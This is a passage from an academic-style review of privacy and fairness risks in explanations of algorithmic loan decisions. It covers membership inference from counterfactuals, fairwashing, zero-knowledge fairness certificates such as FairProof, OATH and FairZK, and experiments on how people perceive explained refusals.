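In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, nine of them on membership inference. They conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works.

An attack that uses explanations can succeed for other reasons. Liu and colleagues used explanations of image classifiers to identify 2.2 to 3.7 percent of the training images while wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent of other images. But a version of their attack without explanations also did much better than older attacks. Measuring what an explanation adds requires comparing the same attack with and without it. Ezzeddine and colleagues came closer to this with recordings of brain activity, where adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy from 58 to 77 percent.

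Attackers may not need access to the model. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider someone who collects the counterfactuals that a lender sent to many applicants. They treat the collection as synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) and combine six existing tests for such data. One test looks at the profiles most similar to a given person's and compares how many are counterfactuals with how many come from an ordinary sample of the population. Suppose the two collections are the same size, and the 20 profiles most like Fiona's are 15 counterfactuals and 5 people from the sample. The ratio of three to one suggests that the model was trained on her record.

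Babaei and colleagues found that such attacks can succeed using only the counterfactuals. Refused applicants who share their letters online to understand a lender's rule could therefore unintentionally expose past borrowers.

### Exposure under a fairness constraint

A group fairness constraint can affect how much a model reveals about individual records even before anyone asks for an explanation. As with the women at Victor's lender, each member of a smaller group has more effect on the group's acceptance rate. A model trained to keep acceptance rates close across groups may therefore depend more on each record from the smaller group.

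Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, used membership inference to measure how much models leak about their training data. They found that fairness constraints significantly increased leakage about the disadvantaged groups the constraints are supposed to help, and that the increase was larger when the training data were more biased. They attribute the increase to a disproportionate change in how much individual records influence the model.

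Later work supports this only in part. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that models leaked more about minority groups in every dataset it examined. But some fairness methods reduced the risk for particular groups, while others shifted it unevenly between groups. A lender therefore can't assume that a fairness constraint will or won't worsen exposure, and should test the finished model separately for each group.

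Both studies tested attacks on the models themselves, so they don't show how much an explanation would add to the leakage. A useful experiment would compare how much the same explanations leak about each group with and without a fairness constraint.

### What the defences cost

Inventing counterfactuals prevents the direct copying that exposed Fiona, but it makes them less realistic. In the German credit data, Goethals found that the average distance from a recommended profile to the nearest real person was 1.2 for CF-K with *k* at 10, compared with 2.5 to 2.9 for programs that start from a real record and alter it. Such programs may also alter a record so little that an attacker can still recognise it. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) measures how often a counterfactual exactly matches a single real record. A lender could easily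 check for such a match before sending a letter.

Differential privacy gives a guarantee against membership inference. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that if the program producing the counterfactuals is ε-differentially private, no attacker can do better than

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (1 − e^(−ε))/2.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for people in the training data and one for people outside it, so random guessing gives 50 percent. Its upper limit is about 55 percent at ε = 0.1, 82 percent at ε = 1 and 98 percent at ε = 3.

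Patel, Shokri and Zick developed private explanations in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020). Oksuz and colleagues describe the paper as arguing that an explanation computed only from a differentially private model can't weaken the model's privacy guarantee. Some explanation methods also use a separate set of real records, and Patel and colleagues protect those records too. A lender that trained a private model and then looked up Fiona's record to write to Lisa would lose the protection.

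This method doesn't protect the applicant's own data if someone else gets hold of her letter. Luo and colleagues, whose study is also in the review, sent in queries of their own to learn how private details were related to the feature scores in explanations. They then used the scores in other people's explanations to reconstruct those people's details. A lender should therefore store explanations as carefully as applications.

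Private training also makes models less accurate. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, it can shift the decision boundary so that people who were refused need to make larger or less practical changes to be accepted. These effects may be uneven. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* found that differential privacy reliably reduced membership inference but could make a model much less useful for small groups, so using it may give the worst decisions to the people who would be most exposed without it.

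A less drastic option is to alter the explanations and leave the model unchanged. The review reports that Benhmida and colleagues tested clipping, masking and adding noise to explanations of image classifiers. These changes cut membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 percent and reduced usefulness by at most 3.3 percent on average. The results are encouraging but come without a guarantee, and an average can hide a larger loss for a small group. Attackers may also be able to remove much of the noise by requesting the same explanation repeatedly and averaging the results. A lender can prevent this by giving the same explanation each time.

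Limiting the number of questions protects past borrowers less than one might expect, because Pawelczyk and colleagues' attack needs only one counterfactual per person, an attacker can open several accounts, and people can pool their letters, as in Babaei and colleagues' study. A strict limit would also stop honest applicants from testing "what if" changes, which Huang and Grote recommend as a way to find errors. With a differentially private model, a lender wouldn't need a limit to protect past borrowers, however many questions applicants asked or letters they shared, because the answers would depend on those borrowers' records only through the model.

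## Certificates of fairness that reveal no one's data

Training a lending model privately protects past borrowers, but the lender's letters can still mislead applicants. An applicant who sees only her own file usually can't tell whether the reason she is given is the true one or just a convenient one. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group without justification. The bank could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan on twice her income, which may well be true. She would also have got it as a member of the favoured group, but the bank doesn't mention that, so she has no reason to contest the decision.

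### Fair-looking explanations of unfair models

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a company could produce such accounts systematically. Fairwashing means giving people the false impression that a model is fair. Their program, LaundryML, takes a complex model that outsiders can't inspect and searches for a short list of if-then rules that makes mostly the same decisions but treats two groups more equally. It looks for lists that keep this sum low:

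(1 − β) × share of decisions that differ from the model's + β × gap between the groups' rates + a small penalty for each rule.

A higher β gives a fairer-looking list that matches the model less well. The program produces 50 candidate lists for each value of β, and the company picks the one it prefers.

In the first test, a group of people complains and the company has to give them all one explanation. A model trained on US census data classified men and women as high earners at rates 13 percentage points apart. The chosen rule list agreed with the model on 90.8 percent of the group's results, but its gap was only 5.8 points. For a model that predicted reoffending in Florida, the gap between racial groups was 17 points in the model and 8 in the rule list, with 74.8 percent agreement. An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most influential feature in the census model and the least influential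 in its rule list.

Explaining one refusal is easier, because the list has to match only that person's result and look fair among people similar to her. For each of 2,634 women whom the census model had rated as low earners, LaundryML found a list that gave the same result as the model and showed no gap between men and women among the people most like her.

None of these women could have detected the trick from her own letter. The complaining group could have noticed mismatches, because the shared list was wrong for about one member in eleven. If 25 random members had compared their results with the list, the chance that it fitted them all would have been only 9 percent. But a mismatch doesn't prove bad faith, since an honest simplification of a complex model also gets some results wrong.

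Later work makes detection look harder. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that a fairwashed explanation can also fit people outside the group it was made for and can carry over to other models. They suggest measuring how much the unfairness varies among all the explanations that fit a model well, because a wide range gives a company more to choose from. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes an attack in which a program recognises an auditor's test queries and answers them with a harmless model. It also reports a proof that, under certain assumptions, detecting fairwashing is NP-hard, so an efficient method that catches every case is unlikely to exist. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies statistical tests that can reveal manipulated audit data, and calls the contest between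 companies and auditors an arms race.

### Proving a statement without showing the evidence

LaundryML works because the company is allowed to describe its model with an approximation that nobody can check against the original. A zero-knowledge proof would let the company prove a statement about the model itself without revealing anything else.

Suppose Omar is colour-blind, and Petra wants to convince him that two balls have different colours without telling him which is red. Omar hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them again. Petra says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Omar can be nearly certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

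The lender's computer creates a file to support a statement about a model, and the applicant's computer checks the file. A false statement has a negligible chance of passing if the lender can't break the underlying cryptography.

The lender also needs a *commitment*, a short code that binds the lender to one model without revealing that model. Without a commitment, it could prove that one model is fair and use another to make its decisions.

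These two tools could already let people check a counterfactual explanation. The agency that scored CK could commit to its formula and prove that the formula gives a better score to the altered profile in its letter. That would rule out a false counterfactual, but the bank's convenient one about income would pass because it is true. The bank's applicant needs to know how the model would treat someone who differs from her only in group membership.

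### FairProof step by step

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by giving each applicant a certificate.

1. The lender commits to its model and publishes the commitment before it takes applications.
2. The applicant sends her details and receives a decision.
3. The lender sets her sex to "man" and measures how far her other details are from the nearest profile that would get a different decision. It then does the same with her sex set to "woman".
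4. It takes the smaller distance as its fairness figure.
5. It sends her the figure with a proof that both the figure and the decision come from the committed model.
6. Her computer checks the proof against the published commitment.

The figure is meant to be the largest ε for which

f(x) = f(x*) for every profile x within a distance ε of x*.

Here *f* is the model and *x** is the applicant. The distance ignores protected traits, so profiles that differ only in sex are at distance zero. (This ε is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.)

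These networks divide all possible profiles into regions with flat walls and apply a linear formula inside each region. To find the distance, the lender searches from the applicant's region, crossing the nearest wall each time, until it reaches a wall where the decision changes. Proving the exact distance to a wall would be slow, so the lender measures to the infinite plane that contains it. The plane is never further away than the wall, so the figure can be too low but not too high.

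Suppose the figure is a distance of 0.3 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ. If it is five years for time in a job, the applicant learns that a man or woman with up to 1.5 years more or less in the job, and otherwise the same details as her, would have received the same result.

Creating a proof took between 1.17 and 4.90 minutes per applicant on average, depending on the dataset and the network. Checking one took seconds, and the certificate for the fastest network was 43.5 kilobytes. But the networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of two to eight units each. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units, so the method would quickly become impractical as networks get larger.

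### How much the figure means

A low figure doesn't necessarily mean unfair treatment. If a model ignores sex and accepts everyone who scores above 0.80, an applicant who scores 0.799 gets a figure close to zero because she is near the cut-off, while one who scores 0.50 gets a much higher figure.

Yadav and colleagues found higher figures for models they considered fairer. They had discouraged those models from fitting the training data too closely, an approach earlier research had linked to fairness. This approach could also move the cut-off away from most people without changing how the model treats men and women, so the test is weak evidence that the figure measures fairness.

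The published steps also seem to have a gap. Victor's probability of 0.81 was below his lender's cut-off for men, 0.82, and above its cut-off for women, 0.72. If the model used only that probability and his sex, the lender would measure a distance of 0.01 to the men's cut-off and 0.09 to the women's, and certify 0.01. But a woman with the same details would get the loan, so by the definition even a figure of zero is too high. The algorithm doesn't appear to check that the model makes the same decision for both sexes. A lender could fix this by proving what the model decides for a man and for a woman with the same details, which is also what the bank's applicant most needs to know.

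The certificate isn't completely private either. The proof discloses only how many walls the search crossed, but the certificate's figure is roughly the distance to a different decision, and Pawelczyk and colleagues used such distances to guess who was in the training data. The risk is probably small for such tiny networks. For larger networks, a lender could disclose less by proving only that the figure exceeds a fixed minimum, such as 0.1.

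### Larger models and whole groups

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of proof to networks with 2.9 million parameters. Its system, PANDA, carries upper and lower limits through the network one layer at a time, which is much faster than searching region by region. For the largest networks, creating a proof took about three to six minutes and checking it took about 9 to 14 seconds.

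Most of these networks recognised handwritten digits. The only one from the fairness research was FairProof's census model, which the researchers tested once. PANDA took 35 seconds to create the proof and FairProof took 66, but PANDA's proof was about 200 times as large. On a small digit network, FairProof failed all five tests because it either ran for over an hour or ran out of memory.

PANDA's bounds are sometimes too loose to confirm a true claim, so a missing certificate doesn't show that a model is unfair. The version the researchers tested also left out the zero-knowledge protection, which they expect to add little time. Because the proof rounds numbers, it doesn't strictly guarantee anything about the original model.

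*OATH* (Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) lets a lender prove that it accepted men and women at similar rates in the decisions it actually gave, which a certificate for one applicant can't show. Each applicant's computer commits to her application, so the lender can't alter it later. An auditor then picks a random sample of decisions, and the lender proves that they came from the model it committed to. The applicant waits about 0.23 seconds for her answer, and the later audit takes 9.7 seconds per decision for a network with 42.5 million parameters.

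The audit sample can be small. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that OATH needs 7,600 proofs where a full check would need a million. If a lender falsified one decision in 1,000, a random sample of 7,600 would miss them all in only about one audit in 2,000. If it falsified one in 10,000, the sample would miss them all 47 percent of the time. So few false decisions would hardly change the acceptance rates, but the audit could miss a false decision in Victor's case.

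FairZK itself uses no individual decisions. It calculates a limit on the gap between groups from the secret model and a few public statistics, such as census averages. For a simple scoring formula (logistic regression), the limit is

gap ≤ ¼ |Σ wᵢδᵢ| + ½ Σ |wᵢ|Δᵢ,

where *wᵢ* is the weight on feature *i*, *δᵢ* is the difference between the groups' averages for it, and *Δᵢ* is the furthest anyone is from their own group's average. The proof took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters.

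This is good for privacy, but the limit can be very loose. Suppose two features have weights of 2 and 1, the groups' averages differ by 0.1 and 0.2, and nobody is more than 0.5 from their group's average. The limit is 0.10 + 0.75 = 0.85, so the lender has proved only that the groups' average scores differ by no more than 85 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found that the limit tracks the actual fairness of models closely, which makes it more useful for comparing models than for judging one. The limit also applies to average scores, and a lender with a fixed cut-off can accept the groups at different rates even when their average scores are equal.

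These systems all certify models that judge each applicant separately, so they wouldn't help Ines. But the hardship fund could use the same tools to commit to the five scores, let each applicant confirm that her own is among them, and prove that exactly three are at least 70 and that those three people got the grants. Ines would learn nothing about the others beyond what her letter told her. She could rule out a secret grant to someone who scored 55, but she couldn't rule out that the fund had invented an applicant.

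### What a certificate can't show

A proof can't show that the measure of similarity is right. FairProof's measure ignores sex but gives every other feature the same weight. If women spend fewer years at one employer because they care for children, a model that favors years in a job can hurt them and still get good certificates, because it treats a man with equally few years just as badly.

The data may also be wrong. If the fund recorded Ines's rent as 400 instead of 900, the proof would confirm that the result was computed correctly from 400. A lender that knows the test in advance can also prepare its training data so that the model passes. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built this way that was over 99 percent accurate on the auditor's data and under 30 percent accurate on new data of the same kind. Six of the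 nine certification schemes the paper examined were at least partly vulnerable, though FairProof and OATH were not.

A certificate also doesn't explain why the lender refused someone. After training its model under the constraint, Victor's lender could prove that it would refuse a woman with his record too. He still wouldn't know that his short payment history counted against him, so he would need a reason or a counterfactual as well.

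Zhong and colleagues warn that companies could present certificates selectively, and that people could read more into them than the proof supports. Companies could then mislead people about fairness using only true statements, which would be a new form of fairwashing.

### A proof or an independent auditor

The older solution is an auditor who sees all the cases and reports only whether the lender passed. A court that reviews other people's files, as in CK's case, has a similar role. Either way, the applicant has to trust the auditor or the court.

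| What she wants to be sure of | Whom or what she trusts with a proof | Whom she trusts with an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation is correct | The cryptography and the checking software | The auditor |
| The lender used the tested model for her | The published commitment | The lender, after the audit ends |
| The test of fairness is a sensible one | Whoever chose it | The auditor, who can object to it |
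| The records are true | The lender and its data suppliers | The auditor, who can ask for documents |
| Other people's files stay private | The lender | The lender and the auditor |

Yadav and colleagues object that an audit depends on a reference dataset and a trusted outsider, can leak details of the model, and doesn't guarantee that the lender uses the same model for everyone. Auditors can also be fooled, and according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation is still an open problem.

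But an auditor can investigate problems that nobody anticipated, such as a mistake in Tomas's file. A proof about the recorded scores would not reveal an error in his score of 70. An auditor could also ask why years in a job matter so much.

Using both is probably best. An auditor could inspect the records and the measure of similarity, and the lender could then prove that each decision came from the model the auditor had approved. The auditor would still see other people's files, but the applicant would no longer have to trust the lender not to switch models afterwards.

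She would also need software to check the proof, and she shouldn't have to get it from the lender. A consumer organisation could run the check for her. It would need to see her application, but nobody else's.

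## How people judge refusals explained with and without other cases

Experiments on explanations need to distinguish *perceived fairness*, how fair people think a decision was, from *detection*, how well they can tell unfair decisions from fair ones. An applicant may feel unfairly treated even after her computer has checked the lender's proof, and another may be content with a letter that hides discrimination. Most experiments have measured only perceived fairness. *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?* (Schoeffer and Kuehl, 2021) proposed studying whether explanations help people with detection.

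Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people rate decisions from 1 (unfair) to 7 (fair) after reading one of two kinds of letter.

| | Rating of fair decisions | Rating of unfair decisions | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing letter | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Revealing letter | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The revealing letter is better for applicants because it shows them which decisions to contest. A researcher who looked only at the average would still recommend the soothing letter, as the ridesharing studies in effect did when they chose explanations by how satisfied people were with them.

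### Four explanations of an insurance price

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote fictional cases in which a computer refuses someone a loan or a promotion, charges a driver more for insurance, moves a passenger off an overbooked flight, or freezes a bank account. In one case, an insurer's program denies its cheapest price to Sarah, who is 35. The researchers compared four styles of explanation.

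| Style | What the insurer tells Sarah | What it cites about others |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | Night driving raised her predicted risk of an accident, and her age lowered it | Nothing |
| Sensitivity (a counterfactual) | She would have qualified if she had done 10 percent or less of her driving at night | Nothing |
| Case-based | Claire, a similar driver aged 38, had an accident the following year | Claire's age, driving habits and accident |
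| Demographic | 29 percent of female drivers and 31 percent of drivers in their thirties qualified | Group rates |

Participants rated whether they understood the process, whether it was fair, whether it used appropriate factors and whether the person deserved the result. In one online experiment, 325 people in five groups judged 12 cases each. Each group saw either one style of explanation throughout or no explanation. The style made little difference, affecting only how fair the process seemed in the loan cases and how appropriate the factors seemed.

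In another experiment, 65 people saw four lenders or four insurers turn down the same person, each with a different style of explanation. This time, case-based explanations made the process seem less fair and the factors less appropriate than sensitivity explanations did. For loans, they also made the refusal seem less deserved.

Most people who are turned down get one letter, so the experiment with a single style is probably closer to their situation, although someone who applies to several lenders could compare letters. Leaving out other people's cases therefore seems to reduce perceived fairness little, if at all, and may increase it. The published tests compare the four styles only with each other, so they don't show whether any of them was better than no explanation.

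Nineteen people also talked through 15 cases each in a laboratory, and several disliked comparisons with a stranger. One pointed out that Joel's poor performance didn't mean Jing would perform badly. Another called a loan applicant a victim of a system that has to "generalise based on, like, somebody else". Group statistics also annoyed people, partly because they gave the person nothing to act on. By contrast, one participant approved of a refusal that told a man he would have got the loan with £2,000 more income.

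These complaints don't show that Ines would dislike hearing about Tomas. Claire is one example from thousands of past customers. She didn't take Sarah's place, and her single accident is weak evidence about anyone else. But Tomas received the last grant, so his score is part of the reason Ines was refused.

Binns and colleagues measured only perceived fairness. They say they were not concerned with how faithfully an explanation conveys a model's logic, and the explanations didn't come from a real model. The decisions affected fictional people, so the participants had nothing to lose.

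### Which explanations expose racial bias

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, came closer to measuring detection. They trained a real model to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend, and a second version on data adjusted to reduce racial bias. Being African American had a weight of 0.177 towards a prediction of reoffending in the original model and −0.036, close to no effect, in the adjusted one.

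Each of 160 online workers saw one of the same four styles of explanation and judged six predictions from one version of the model. For two of the six defendants, changing only their race would have reversed the original model's prediction. The researchers could therefore check whether the fairness ratings reflected this known problem.

Participants rated the original model as less fair than the adjusted one, and the predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others. Both differences were statistically significant. The style of explanation mainly affected how well participants noticed unfairness to an individual. They distinguished the two kinds of prediction more clearly with sensitivity and case-based explanations, which concern one defendant, than with input influence and demographic explanations, which describe the whole model or its data.

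The sensitivity explanation for a defendant called Iliana was that if she had been Caucasian, the program would have predicted that she would not reoffend. This exposes discrimination against her without using anyone else's record. But the evidence that sensitivity explanations work best is fairly weak, because their advantage in the original model was significant only after the researchers accounted for participants' views on race.

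In the case-based explanation, participants read that the training data contained ten people identical to Iliana, six of whom had reoffended. Participants tended to rate this style as less fair overall, with some reason, since for 16 percent of the test cases most of the identical people had done the opposite of what the model predicted.

It is also hard to tell from the ratings for this style whether people detected the influence of race. The predictions that depended on race were all close calls, and the original model was on average only 52 percent confident in them. Somebody who learned that barely half of the identical people had reoffended might call the prediction unfair because it was almost a coin toss, without suspecting that race affected it. The sensitivity explanation avoids this ambiguity by mentioning race. One participant who read such an explanation objected to "racial profiling".

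Participants' prior attitudes also affected their judgments. A third of participants thought race was a fair or neutral factor to use, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one. They may have noticed the effect of race and not minded it, but fairness ratings can't show whether they noticed it. People who trusted machine learning became more confident that a prediction was fair when they read an explanation of the whole model.

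Dodge and colleagues' program reported each change that would reverse the prediction, including a change of race, but a lender could easily prevent this kind of detection by leaving race out of its explanations.

Bias is also harder to notice when a model uses a proxy for a protected trait than when it uses the trait directly. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) examined both kinds of bias against female applicants. When the model used a proxy, people who generally trusted AI rated its decisions as fairer than other people did, but trust made no significant difference when the model used the trait directly.

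### A stranger who got the loan

Binns and colleagues' case-based explanations cited people similar to the applicant whose records supported the refusal. An organisation could instead cite somebody who succeeded, which is closer to telling Ines about Tomas. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of explanation, using survey answers from 2022. Each of 698 people in the United States read about one of six decisions by an AI system and ranked six explanations of it.

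For a refused loan, the most popular explanations were a counterfactual and a contrast with an applicant who got the loan. Across all six decisions, people liked a complete list of reasons best. They gave the lowest rating to a brief comparison with someone who received the same result.

This suggests that people don't object to every comparison. The case of someone who got the loan shows a refused applicant what she lacked, whereas another refusal shows only that she wasn't the only one turned down. But the counterfactual was about as popular, and for a loan with a fixed standard it can give her the same information without using anyone else's record.

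Ahn and colleagues measured preference, trust and understanding, so their results don't show which explanation seemed fairest or made unfair treatment easiest to detect. The other applicant was fictional, and people might like the contrast less if they knew the lender could put their own details in somebody else's letter.

### An explanation and a chance to appeal

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, first asked 58 people to compare five explanations of a refused home loan. Forty-three percent preferred a combination of input influence and counterfactuals, and 14 percent preferred a similar past case. Participants also chose the past case least often when asked which explanations would best help someone contest the decision.

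In the main experiment, 267 people read that a bank had refused a loan to somebody called Kim. The researchers varied four things:

- whether the bank explained the weight of each factor and what would have led to approval
- whether an employee checked decisions about which the program was unsure
- whether Kim could appeal, either by sending new information or by asking for a different human to decide
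- whether the loan was for a house or a holiday

The explanation made people think the bank had informed Kim better. Either form of appeal made the procedure seem fairer. The employee's checks had no detectable effect, and the purpose of the loan didn't change these results. People's overall fairness ratings were predicted more strongly by how fair they found the procedure than by how well informed they thought Kim was.

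An organisation that can't disclose other people's cases could therefore partly make up for that by offering a review. For Ines, the review could also cover Tomas's file. Yet an appeal alone may not make people feel heard. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's chance to express a view at −1.84 without an appeal and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one.

Yurrita and colleagues measured only perceived fairness, since they had no unfair version of Kim's refusal to compare with a fair one. Some participants also thought that an algorithm couldn't be biased, which would make an unfair decision look fair to them. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) hypothesizes more generally that people judge a system mainly by their own, often mistaken, idea of how it works.

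### Judging fairness by what would have changed

Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, offers a reason why people might prefer counterfactuals. On this view, an explanation is valuable to a person because it gives her evidence about whether a past decision was fair. Two kinds of counterfactual provide that evidence:

- *Positive evidence* shows that something under her control would have led to a better result. "You would have got the loan if you had paid off $2,000 of debt" is stronger evidence than the same sentence with $5,000 and a change of career.
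- *Negative evidence* shows that changing an irrelevant trait, such as her race or sex, would not have led to a better result.

Leben cites an experiment about Anna, who picks one of two envelopes, gets the harder sum and fails to solve it in time. When asked how things could have gone better for her, most people say she could have picked the other envelope, and few mention that the organisers could have let her use a calculator. This shows that people think first of what a person could have done differently, but it doesn't show that they find a decision fairer when such an alternative exists. Leben calls the psychological part of the argument speculative.

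The idea of negative evidence fits Dodge and colleagues' results well, because explanations exposed discrimination most clearly when they showed that a change of race reversed the prediction. Positive evidence suits a loan better than a hardship grant. Ines had little control over her need, yet a rule that helps the neediest first can still be fair. Leben's theory partly allows for this, since under it people should get certain goods, such as emergency medical care, whatever they did to need them.

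A group fairness constraint creates a more direct conflict. If Victor's lender uses separate cut-offs for men and women, it can't give him negative evidence, because he would have got the loan as a woman. One solution Leben mentions is to give such counterfactuals to historically disadvantaged groups but not to privileged ones, which would deny Victor the real reason for his refusal.

### When the reason is the fairness objective

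Recent studies provide little evidence of how Victor would react to a letter that gave the lender's fairness objective as the reason. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) comes closest. In two experiments, 1,193 people judged algorithms for hiring and bail, including some that openly gave priority to disadvantaged groups. Telling participants that hiring is unjust to marginalised groups slightly lowered their ratings of how fair hiring procedures are, but didn't change their other fairness ratings of hiring. A lender might therefore not change many minds by describing the injustice its constraint is meant to correct. But the study measured general opinions about algorithms and hiring, and no participant had to accept a refusal.

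Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) found tentative evidence that people rely slightly more on models trained to be fair when they don't know a person's sensitive trait, such as gender, and less once they learn it. If that also holds for people who are refused, mentioning Victor's sex could make the constraint less acceptable to him, even though the letter would be more honest. However, reliance on a model is not the same as perceived fairness or detection.

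Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, studied the people who make decisions. Forty-eight participants decided whether to grant parole alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with both the recommendations and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. They were less biased by sex and ethnicity with the chart than when they decided alone. But the researchers had balanced the recommendations between groups, and adding the chart to the recommendations improved fairness only marginally. The charts showed randomly generated levels of bias, so the study doesn't show whether people would detect real bias.

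### Refusals that affect the participants themselves

People may judge an explanation differently when the refusal is their own. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), participants learned that an algorithm had decided for or against them, and saw error rates that were either similar or different across demographic groups. Yurrita and colleagues cite this research for *outcome favourability bias*, the tendency to rate a process as fairer when it gives you what you want. They described Kim's loan in the third person to reduce that bias, and acknowledge that participants might have reacted differently if the loan had been their own.

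*Skin-Deep Bias* (2026) put participants through a simulated job interview with an AI and rejected all of them. It varied the appearance of the interviewer's avatar, not the explanation, and measured perceived fairness.

A better test for cases like Ines's would offer three real bonuses to every five participants and refuse the other two. Some would learn the score of the person who got the last bonus, some only the cut-off, and some only that the organisers aimed to be fair. The organisers would also plant mistakes in half of the refusals, such as a wrongly recorded score, and let everyone appeal. Ratings would measure perceived fairness, and detection would be

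share of mistaken refusals that people appeal − share of correct refusals that people appeal.

If 60 percent of people appealed mistaken refusals and 50 percent appealed correct ones, the explanation would have helped them little, however fair they thought it was. The organisers would have to pay everyone the bonus afterwards.
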